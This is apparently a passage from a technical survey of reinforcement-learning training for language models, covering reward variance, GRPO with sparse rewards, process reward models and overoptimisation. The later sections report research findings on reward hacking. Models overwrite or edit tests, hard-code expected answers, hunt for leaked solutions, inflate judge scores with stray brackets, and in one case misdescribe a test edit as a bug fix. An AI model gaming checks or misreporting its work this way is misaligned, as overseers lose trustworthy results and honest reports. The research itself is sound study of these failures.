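The simplest idea is to multiply all the scores by a constant. With exact gradients and no KL penalty, this has the same effect as a higher learning rate. In practice, developers estimate the gradient from a few answers. When the true differences between scores are small, these estimates may be mostly noise, and multiplying the scores amplifies that noise too. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, scaling the scores didn't change the overall pattern of results.

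GRPO already rescales each prompt's advantages by the spread of its scores. With exact gradients, this would reduce B's lead over A in the four-answer example from a factor of 45 to about 1.8. However, in 92% of groups of eight, every answer would be the first answer, so the scores would be identical and there would be nothing to rescale.

*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) adjusts the scores within each group of answers to increase their variance without changing their average or order. For example, scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 could become 0.02, 0.51 and 1.00. A trivial difference between two answers could then have as much influence as an important one.

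Another method, *ReDit* (2025), adds random noise to rewards that take only a few values, and reports faster training and better results. It cites the theorem on reward variance as support. The theorem doesn't explain the benefit, because noise with an average of zero changes neither an answer's expected score nor the exact gradient. Any gain must have another cause, such as more varied exploration.

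Developers can also try to separate the scores when they train the reward model. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the developers of Llama 2 subtracted a margin m from the score difference in the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) - m\big).$$

The margin is larger when annotators express a stronger preference. With a score difference of 1, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so the margin makes training push the scores further apart. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) sets the margins from data about which of two preferences is stronger.

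A reward margin between responses that the language model would never write may not increase the variance of the reward across its own responses. In the Pythia-2.8B experiment, reward variance rose from 0.314 to 0.630 as the share of on-policy pairs rose from 0% to 100%. Razin and colleagues still consider how best to increase reward variance an open question.

Other researchers keep the rewards unchanged and choose prompts with higher reward variance. *MMR1* (2025), which trains models to reason about images and text, proves that the expected improvement from a basic policy gradient step is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance, and uses this result to decide which prompts to sample. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) gives more attempts to prompts with high reward variance. It estimates the time saved by treating the −1/3 power law as the actual training time, but Razin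 and colleagues proved only that training takes at least that long.

### Answers that are good enough to stall training

Training that starts with high reward variance can also stall. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied prompts with one excellent answer, one mediocre answer and many bad ones. Suppose these answers have true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, and the policy writes the excellent answer 0.1% of the time and the mediocre one 10% of the time. The reward variance is high, at about 0.3. But the mediocre answer is a hundred times as likely as the excellent one and scores well above average, so its logit rises about 90 times as fast.

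The policy soon writes the mediocre answer almost every time. Even if the excellent answer still had a probability of 0.1%, the reward variance would be only about 0.00004, and the gradient would be close to zero. Shang and colleagues proved that the delay before the policy learns the excellent answer can be arbitrarily long if that answer is rare enough at the start. Their proof assumes exact gradients and answers that share no features, so raising the logit of one answer doesn't directly raise that of another. If the two answers do share features, the delay may disappear.

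A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 avoids the delay, because the excellent answer is then the only one that scores above average. Shang and colleagues call this a beneficial error. Other errors are harmless, such as a wrong score for an answer the policy almost never writes. But a bad answer with a mediocre score can slow training even if its score is too low to cause reward hacking.

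They used this analysis to design a new measure of accuracy. It ignores a ranking mistake if the worse answers score below the language model's current average, because training generally won't make such answers more likely. They compared 13 reward models on each of four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Even together, the variance and accuracy at the start of training don't reliably predict which reward model will work best.

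Rewards for partial success can also give a model too little to learn from. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions in the same answer. One such instruction was to start the answer with a verb. A partial reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and a strict reward gave 1 only if the model followed both. In some cases where one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, the model learned only the easier one with the partial reward but learned both with the strict reward. In other cases with a similar gap, the model learned both quickly with the partial reward but failed to do so with the strict reward.

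## Mathematics problems on which every attempt scores zero

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a short program can score a language model's attempts without a reward model, giving 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training on these scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The score is much closer to the intended objective than a reward model's, although the language model can still reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. But if a problem is so hard that every attempt fails, the language model learns nothing from it, just as failed attempts at the combination lock gave the agent no direction.

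### Groups that give no signal

Many developers train on these rewards with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of G attempts at each problem, often eight. If attempt i has a score of r_i, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma(r)},$$

where r̄ is the mean of the group's scores and σ(r) is their standard deviation. A clipped update like PPO's then applies this advantage to every token of the attempt. The group's mean takes the place of PPO's critic.

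If two of eight attempts are right, each has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong attempt has −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight are right. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the chance that all G attempts are right is p^G and the chance that all are wrong is (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a group with no signal is

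$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate | No signal, 8 attempts | No signal, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | almost 0 |

The formula gives the same result for a success rate of 99% as for 1%, but a group of eight right answers does no harm because the model has already learned that problem. The loss comes from groups of eight wrong answers, on the problems where the model has most to learn. The reward variance, p(1 − p), is also close to zero on these problems. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, add that a KL penalty, if the objective includes one, still acts on these groups. With no reward to oppose it, the penalty could undo some of what the model has learned.

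The paper also reports the number of problems on which every attempt scored zero, before and after one epoch of GRPO, for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct. DAPO-MATH is the harder of the two collections of problems.

| Model | Problems | Before training | After one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
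| 7 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH | 79.2% | 77.5% |

The model can sometimes solve some of these problems. If it succeeds on a problem 5% of the time, eight attempts all fail about two times in three, and a later group of attempts may include a success. Still, an epoch of training reduced the shares of problems on which every attempt scored zero by only 2 to 6 percentage points.

### Scoring every step

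A wrong solution often contains some good steps. A process reward model is a neural network that scores each step of a solution, so it can give different scores to two wrong attempts. The simplest way to use it with GRPO is to combine the step scores into one score for the whole attempt, such as their minimum or product, and train on that score instead of correctness.

A single mistake by the process reward model can greatly reduce the product of the step scores. Ten steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.60, but if the model wrongly gives one of them 0.1, the product drops to 0.06. Agrawal and colleagues found that the products matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500, a fairly easy test set. They matched it much less well on harder problems, where the proxy was most needed, and many correct solutions to those problems had low scores.

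They tracked what happened on about 3,000 MATH problems that still had only zero scores after an epoch of GRPO. Training on the product raised the product quickly, while the share of correct answers stayed almost flat. Incorrect answers with high scores tended to be longer than those with low scores, to have more steps, and to repeat certain stylistic words. In one example, the problem was to inscribe a circle in a square, a second square in that circle and a second circle in that square, and to compare the smallest circle's area with the largest square's. The model trained on the product wrote out neat numbered steps, most of them plausible, and reached a wrong answer. (The ratio is π/8.)

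Flat correctness is weak evidence of reward hacking here, because correctness also stayed near zero on these problems under ordinary GRPO and under VeriGate, the method that Agrawal and colleagues propose. A comparison with a second process reward model, Math-Shepherd, is more convincing:

| Training signal | Score from the model used in training | Score from Math-Shepherd | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
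| Product of step scores | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

Answers from training on the product scored more than twice as high as VeriGate's on the process reward model used in training, but less than a quarter as high as VeriGate's on Math-Shepherd, another process reward model. This suggests that much of the gain came from quirks of the model used in training.

When Agrawal and colleagues trained the smaller model on all of MATH, the product did much worse than ordinary GRPO, with an average accuracy of 10.0% over six benchmarks compared with 24.8%. The larger model did only slightly worse with the product, averaging 40.9% compared with 42.0%. When they trained the smaller model only on the hard problems, the product helped, and accuracy on MATH-500 was 36.4% compared with 20.0% for GRPO. The model evidently learned something from the step scores that was useful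 on easier problems, even though it still failed the problems it was training on.

### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

VeriGate uses correctness as the training signal whenever it provides one. If a group contains both right and wrong attempts, the update is the same as in GRPO. If all the attempts are right, there is no reward signal and none is needed. Training uses the process reward model only when all the attempts are wrong.

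In that case, each step is judged by its own score and the scores of the steps that follow it. If r_{i,k} is the score of step k in attempt i, which has S_i steps, the value of step j is

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}.$$

VeriGate subtracts the mean of these sums over all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation. Every token in a step gets the result as its advantage. Suppose a group consists of two wrong attempts, one with step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 and the other with 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Their first steps score the same, but the first attempt has a better second step, so its first step has a sum of 1.8 rather than 1.2 and an advantage of 1.70 rather than 0.74.

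Agrawal and colleagues prove that multiplying all the sums in a group by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, leaves the advantages unchanged. The mean and standard deviation change in step with the sums, so the effects cancel. The model therefore gains nothing from a habit that inflates every sum for a problem equally.

This guarantee is narrow. Ordinary GRPO already has the same property for scores of whole attempts, since it also subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. A new habit usually appears in some attempts before others, so it can raise their sums above the rest and become more common. The guarantee also doesn't cover a fixed bonus on each step's score, which favours long solutions. A bonus of 0.1 per step adds 1.0 to the first sum of a ten-step attempt but only 0.3 to that of a three-step attempt.

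Restricting when the step scores apply seems to matter more. The table gives the smaller model's average accuracy over the six benchmarks after training on MATH.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctness only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores on every problem | 10.0% |
| Product only when all attempts fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step advantages on every problem | 21.7% |
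| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate improved on GRPO by about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one, averaging the relative gains on each benchmark. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points respectively. About two-thirds of the 12% comes from AIME 2024, where the larger model solved three of the 30 problems instead of two. With the smaller model, the best correctness-only method was Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread. It averaged 26.6%, about one point below VeriGate.

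### Binary and continuous rewards

Besides using a process reward model, a designer can give partial credit by replacing the binary score with a continuous one, such as the share of tests a program passes or the overlap between the model's answer and the right one. Two failed attempts then rarely get the same score, so the group gives a training signal.

GRPO can make that signal much too strong. If seven attempts score 0 and the eighth scores 0.01, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had scored 1, because dividing by the spread of the scores removes the difference in scale. This can't happen with binary rewards, since a group with mixed scores always contains at least one attempt that passed the check.

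In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) recommends giving partial credit to models whose reward is stuck at zero. If the model then begins to exploit a reward with several components, Verma recommends making those components depend on correctness, because in one run the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. VeriGate follows a similar principle, but it switches the extra signal off when some attempts succeed, whereas Verma's rule ties the extra reward to success.

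Adding a weighted correctness score to every step score works less well. Agrawal and colleagues tried this and found that larger weights brought no consistent improvement. Shang and colleagues found with their pairs of instructions that partial credit does not always help a model reach full success. The model can also learn to earn only the easier part of the reward, such as the part for correct formatting.

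### Ten branches and no correct path

Some kinds of partial credit depend on success elsewhere, and they vanish on the same problems as the original reward. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) demonstrated this with a graph-search task. The graph is a star with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model receives a list of connections and has to write out the path from the centre to a given tip. A solver that picked a random branch and copied it correctly would succeed one time in ten, but Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never produced a correct path, so it must have had trouble even following a branch.

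Dr. GRPO learned nothing, as expected. Prakash and Buvanesh then tested three methods that might have been expected to cope better:

- VinePPO completes the solution several times from just before a step and several times from just after it, and rewards the step for any rise in the success rate. This difference has the same form as potential-based shaping. When every completion fails, it is zero minus zero.
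- Rewarding Progress does the same but lets another model, the prover, write the completions. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two provers that solved about 65% and 85% of the graphs, and about half or more of the steps then had a non-zero reward. The model being trained still failed, and often filled its answers with repeated characters or words. They suspect that the provers were too unlike it.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the model for getting at least one of N attempts right, which should encourage variety. When failure is almost certain, it puts very large weights on the failed attempts and pushes the model away from everything it writes. The answers again broke down into repetition. A stronger KL penalty prevented the breakdown, but the model still learned nothing.

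All four methods worked on a smaller star with three branches of three nodes, where the model succeeded about 20% of the time before training. The methods could therefore make occasional successes more frequent but couldn't produce a first success.

The model did learn to solve the large graphs when half the training graphs were easier ones with five branches of five nodes, using Dr. GRPO and no other change. The average score is flat over the hard problems alone, but it has a slope over the mixture, and the skills that raise it carry over to the hard problems. The prover that solved 65% of the large graphs had trained only on the five-by-five ones.

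The mixture is itself a proxy, and training on it can teach the model a method that fails on the hard problems. With two-branch graphs as the easy half, the model often explored only two branches before answering. It learned to look up the answer in the list of connections, without backtracking, when the easy graphs had five branches of two nodes each. In both cases the average reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. Mixing all four kinds of graph in equal shares worked, so a designer may not have to know in advance which easy problems teach the right skill. However, the experiments used one small model on one artificial task, and Prakash and Buvanesh leave open how far the finding extends to mathematics or programming.

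### Choosing problems by difficulty

Developers of larger models also control difficulty through the choice of problems. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, uses dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose attempts are all right or all wrong and draws more until the batch is full. The model can then learn from every group in the batch, but at a success rate of 1% it takes about 13 groups, or just over 100 attempts, to find one that DAPO can keep. The model also learns nothing from the problems that are discarded. In the comparison by Agrawal and colleagues, DAPO averaged 24.6% with the smaller model, no better than GRPO.

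An adaptive curriculum instead changes the difficulty as the model improves. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 400 tasks, used as the second of four stages of reinforcement learning for a reasoning model, after a warm-up on mathematics and puzzles. The model's final scores reflect all four stages, so they don't isolate the curriculum's contribution.

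Other developers measure how much rewards vary over repeated attempts at each problem and keep the problems where the variation is high, much as MMR1 does for images and text. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) used this method to select programming tasks that models sometimes solve. Gui read the attempts and found that in many of them the model was searching for the official solution instead of working one out.

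### Faulty tests and honest solutions out of reach

Programming tasks have verifiable rewards too, because a program can run tests on each solution. But tests can contain mistakes, and a model may be able to edit them or write code that recognises them. An attempt that exploits the tests in any of these ways scores 1, the same as a correct solution.

GRPO's formula shows why hard problems make this worse. Suppose one of eight attempts exploits the tests. If the other seven fail, the exploit has an advantage of 2.65 and is the only attempt that training makes more likely. If four of the others are correct, all five passing attempts have an advantage of 0.77, so training also makes the honest approach more likely. When honest attempts all score zero, the exploit may be the only way to raise the score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the general point that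 a simple score gives the same value to very different behaviours, and that optimisation favours whichever is easiest to reach.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested how problem difficulty affects whether a 4-billion-parameter model learns to pass programming problems by overwriting the tests. The model learned to do so in all ten training runs on hard problems, which it initially solved 20% of the time, and in six of ten runs on easier problems, which it initially solved 49% of the time. In those six runs, it took about 70 steps longer on average to learn the exploit than it did on the hard problems.

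The difficulty of the exploit also affects how quickly a model learns it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a hint that gave away the answer. When the hint was direct, the model reached nearly the maximum reward within a few training steps. When using the hint required up to three steps of inference, training took longer but ended at about the same reward.

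Most other experiments test finished models. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the written specification and told the models to follow the specification, so any pass violated that instruction. On tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% when one expected value was wrong and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. Allowing repeated submissions raised the average pass rate across all models on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%.

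Models don't always cheat on impossible tasks, however. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the altered problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming puzzles. On the contradictory versions of those puzzles, changing the instructions cut its pass rate from 92% to 1%. On SWE-bench, letting it stop and ask for human help cut the rate from 54% to 9%. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which also used impossible Python tasks, a Qwen model edited the test file in 18 runs despite being told not to, then described the edit as a bug fix.

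Because every task in ImpossibleBench is impossible, it can't show how often the same models would cheat on tasks they could solve honestly. Two other benchmarks allow that comparison. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents hard LiveCodeBench problems with the tests visible. Nine of the 154 problems had faulty tests that rejected some valid answers, and some of those nine were practically impossible to pass honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) made multi-step data and programming tasks harder without changing the available exploits. Successful honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones. The table gives the share of LiveCodeBench problems on which agents hard-coded the expected answers, and the share of multi-step runs in which they used any exploit.

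| Agent or model | Tasks | Honest route easier | Honest route harder or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | LiveCodeBench | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | LiveCodeBench | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | LiveCodeBench | 0% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Multi-step | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| o3 | Multi-step | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Multi-step | 0% | 1.2% |

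The LiveCodeBench contrast is very large, but the last column covers only nine problems, and its 44.4% is four of them. It is also debatable whether hard-coding an arbitrary expected answer is always cheating when the tests reject other valid answers. Thaman's differences are smaller but more consistent, with an increase for all 13 models. The increases from zero are not statistically significant on their own. The harder tasks also had tighter time and memory limits, so the length of the honest solution may not be the only cause.

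The pattern extends beyond programming. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid solutions and exploitable bugs in files that models could read while playing text games. They made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, and the Tower of Hanoi harder by adding discs. For most models and games, exploitation rose steadily with difficulty.

Gui's study, which tested more recent models, found that they usually started searching for a leaked solution after an honest attempt had stalled. Searches were rare on the easier problems, and more models tended to search on harder ones, even though Gui had removed the official solutions. Gui argues that models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers, but the experiment involved no training, so it can't confirm that. Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained model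 is at least consistent with training playing a role. The one trained mainly on examples exploited 0.6% of the standard tasks, and R1-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning alone, exploited 13.9%.

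## Narrow peaks in learned rewards

When a language model trains against a learned reward for long enough, the reward usually keeps rising while the quality of the model's answers improves at first and then falls. Researchers call this fall overoptimisation. One recent proposal is that it tends to happen where the learned reward has narrow peaks, and that training can avoid much of it by steering towards broad peaks.

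### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

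To measure how far the language model had moved, they used d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. One formula fitted the gain in gold score for best-of-n sampling, and another fitted it for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constants α and β differ between the formulas and depend on the reward model. A larger β makes the gain run out sooner. The gold score peaks at half the distance at which the whole gain is gone with best-of-n sampling, and at 37% of it with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

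Larger proxy reward models and more training data both led to higher gold scores. A KL penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the curve, much like stopping early, but did not improve the curve itself. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall in the gold score, because it would only slow the score's rise. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart effects, in which training produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn to favour length, and the language model may then write answers that are far too long.

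### From narrow peaks to reward errors

The KL penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, where the reward model is most reliable. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes steering the language model towards regions where the reward is accurate, even if they are far from that starting point.

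Suppose a judge gives a wrong answer 1 point out of 5, but gives it 5 points after someone adds a few brackets. Both versions are equally wrong, so at least one of the scores is a mistake. More generally, if true quality changes only gradually between similar answers, a narrow peak in the reward indicates an error. Finding such errors directly would require new labels throughout training. Ackermann and colleagues instead penalise the size (norm) of the policy gradient, which requires no labels.

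The penalty favours flat optima because training takes noisy steps and is usually slightly off the top of a peak, where a narrow peak is steeper than a flat one. It does not lower the top itself, since the slope there is zero for any smooth peak, however narrow. Suppose one peak has a height of 1.2 and a curvature of 100, another has a height of 1 and a curvature of 1, and training is 0.05 away from the top in each case. The rewards are 1.075 and 0.999, so the narrow peak scores higher without the penalty. The slopes are 5 and 0.05, so subtracting a penalty of 0.01 times the squared slope reduces the narrow peak's score to 0.825 and leaves the flat peak's at 0.999.

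**Flat optima have few sharp pairs.** Call two outputs a sharp pair if they are within a distance δ of each other but their proxy rewards differ by more than K. Ackermann and colleagues consider a policy whose output is a list of numbers, with normally distributed noise Z around an average output. They assume that the proxy's slope changes by at most B per unit of distance. If small changes to the parameters barely lower the expected proxy reward, small shifts in the average output barely lower it either, which limits the proxy's slope there to some bound G. If K/δ is greater than G, there are no sharp pairs within a radius r = (K/δ − G)/B of the average output. The chance that two sampled outputs form a sharp pair is therefore at most 2P(‖Z‖ > r). A flatter optimum gives a smaller G and a larger r, which lowers this chance's upper bound.

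**Sharp pairs imply reward errors.** Suppose the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, so it differs by at most Lδ between two outputs in a sharp pair. If K is greater than Lδ, the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss, which measures how badly it predicts preferences, exceeds that of the true reward by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\, P(\text{sharp pair}),$$

where σ is the logistic function. If Lδ is 0.2 and K is 2, people would choose the better of the two outputs at most 55% of the time, but the proxy predicts at least 88%. If one sampled pair in ten is sharp, the excess loss is at least 0.022.

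The training method needs two gradients per update. It computes the gradient g₁ of the loss (minus the expected proxy reward), shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that increases the loss, and computes the gradient g₂ there. The parameters θ then change according to

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left[g_1 + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g_2 - g_1)\right],$$

where η is the learning rate, ε sets the size of the shift and γ sets the strength of the penalty. If γ equals ε, as it did in the mathematics experiments, the bracket reduces to g₂, so training follows the slope at the shifted point.

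In principle, g₂ requires new answers from the shifted model, but Ackermann and colleagues reused the old ones. Sampling new answers gave worse results in single test runs, probably because it added noise. Reuse also saves time. In one experiment, generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, while the extra gradient raised the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

### Reference resets

Ackermann and colleagues first tested the idea without adding an explicit penalty to favour flat regions. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using a large reward model as the true reward. They kept the KL penalty, but every 200 steps they replaced its reference model with the current language model. Ordinary gradient descent already tends slightly towards flat regions, and they expected this tendency to take effect late in each interval.

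In a run with Pythia-1B, the gradient norm jumped after each reset while the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm fell. Sharpness, measured as the largest drop in proxy reward under 32 random parameter changes, fell with it. The reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on the language model's current answers also fell.

This fits the argument, but quantities that all change during a run can be correlated without one causing another. The loss is also an imperfect measure of reward error, because it partly depends on how much the answers differ in quality. Even a perfect reward model has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on two equally good answers.

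The next table shows how often the true reward ranked a model's summary above a reference summary.

| Training | Pythia-1B | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO with a fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO with reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the four models, and Pythia-1B with resets did better than the larger Pythia-2.8B without them. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained nothing.

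In theory, resets only weaken the penalty. If every interval runs to completion, five intervals with a penalty strength of 0.3 give the same optimal policy as a single run at 0.06. When Ackermann and colleagues compared these two settings, the proxy scores were similar after 1,200 steps, but the true reward was much higher with resets.

Flatness may be only part of the reason resets help. Ackermann and colleagues also suggest that each reset holds the model near the good region it has just found, which a weaker penalty doesn't do. Gradually weakening the penalty during training recovered only some of the benefit of resets.

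### Explicit regularisation

Gradient regularisation, the explicit penalty on the gradient norm, replaced the KL penalty in the remaining experiments. In a test of general instruction following, GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the preferences and judged the final answers. Gradient regularisation did best at all three model sizes. With the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters, its win rate was 59.2%, compared with 52.8% for a KL penalty, 49.2% for resets and 44.2% with no regularisation. Ackermann and colleagues also repeated the whole process for three reward models, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Gradient regularisation did best with the two weaker reward models, and resets did best with the strongest.

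They also trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version, a program checked the answers. In the other, a small language model judged them. It was given the problem, the correct answer and the response, and scored the response's correctness from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of test problems that each model actually solved.

| Regularisation | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
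|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the judge and no regularisation showed severe reward hacking, as its final accuracy was far lower than before training. In a run with the smaller model, the judge's scores rose sharply after accuracy had peaked, and the gradient norm rose as the hacking began. The answers contained excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. Gradient regularisation prevented the collapse, but training with the program still gave better results than with the judge. Only the smaller model's figures are averages over three runs.

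The program's reward also had a weakness, since it gave up to 3 points for formatting and only 2 for a correct answer. Without regularisation, the smaller model scored slightly higher on formatting but solved fewer problems. Ackermann and colleagues regard this as a kind of reward hacking, though the larger reward for formatting also encouraged this behaviour.

They found a similar problem on MATH, a harder dataset, and concluded that ordinary training concentrates on easy questions. The table groups the test questions by the model's accuracy on their category before training.

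| Accuracy before training | No regularisation, step 250 | No regularisation, step 1,000 | Gradient regularisation, step 250 | Gradient regularisation, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 15.2% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| 20–40% | 39.0% | 37.6% | 39.8% | 41.8% |
| 40–60% | 57.7% | 56.2% | 57.9% | 58.7% |
| 60–80% | 76.2% | 73.9% | 75.7% | 76.5% |
| Over 80% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 87.9% | 89.2% |

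The evidence that the model focused on easy questions is mixed. Without regularisation, only the easiest group improved after step 250, but the second-easiest group declined the most. The reward also included up to 1 point for features such as numbered lists, so the model may have become less accurate here too because it was optimising for formatting. The benefit of regularisation is clearer, since every group improved with it between steps 250 and 1,000.

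### Sharp rewards in image generation

Distances are easier to define for images than for text, because an image is a list of numbers. The reward model's slope with respect to each pixel is also available, and some methods train an image generator directly on it. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which a change too small for people to notice makes a classifier mislabel an image. They define the sharpness of a reward r as

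$$S_1 = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[r(x) - \min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert<\rho} r(x+\epsilon)\Big].$$

This is the average drop in reward when each image x moves by up to a small distance ρ in the worst direction. Kim and Sim estimate it by taking one step against the reward's slope.

Researchers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a reward model called HPSv2 and used two other reward models, PickScore and ImageReward, as stand-ins for human preference. During training, sharpness had a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward. As in the Pythia run, these correlations don't establish that sharpness caused the lower scores.

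The method replaces an image's reward with the lowest reward nearby, which flattens narrow peaks. It shifts both the image and the generator's parameters in the direction that lowers the reward, then trains the generator using the gradient at the shifted point. The table shows the results for two existing training methods, AlignProp and ReFL.

| Training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
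| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, flattened reward | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL, flattened reward | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

Ordinary AlignProp raised the HPSv2.1 score but lowered PickScore, which is a sign of reward hacking. With the flattened reward, all three scores rose, and HPSv2.1 rose much more than it had with ordinary AlignProp. Flattening therefore seems to have made the proxy both easier to improve and more reliable.

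The gains were smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, a more recent generator. The evaluation also relied mostly on reward models, which may share some of HPSv2's errors. Kim and Sim therefore asked 17 people to compare images from two larger generators. The participants preferred the flattened version in 57–65% of comparisons for appearance and 57–68% for how well the image matched the prompt. Kim and Sim consider this study too small to be conclusive.

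### Limits of flatness as a guide

If the true reward is smooth, a sharp pair implies a reward error, but the learned reward can also be wrong without containing any sharp pairs. For example, a reward model that scores longer answers higher may add only a little for each extra sentence. Similar answers then get similar scores, but training still produces answers that are far too long. On the line of eleven points, the proxy 10 − x also changes evenly, and optimising it leads to the wrong end. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that gradient regularisation could even cause reward hacking if the proxy has a flat but wrong maximum, though they did not see this in their experiments.

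The gradient can also be small for a reason unrelated to the reward's shape, because a softmax policy's gradient nearly vanishes once one answer dominates. If the policy chooses between two answers and writes a hacked one 99.99% of the time, the slope of the expected reward with respect to that answer's logit is only about 0.001, even if the hacked answer scores 10 points more than the alternative. A policy that chooses evenly between two honest answers with scores 0.1 apart has a slope of 0.025. The gradient norm late in training may therefore be low only because the policy has settled on one answer, good or bad.

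The proofs are also difficult to apply to text because they assume continuous outputs with a meaningful distance between them. The answers "x = 12" and "x = 13" differ by one character, but one may be right and the other wrong, so the true reward isn't smooth in the number of changed characters. The argument needs a distance based on meaning, under which an answer with extra brackets is close to the same answer without them. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring this distance with a language model's internal representations, but they don't test such a distance in their experiments.

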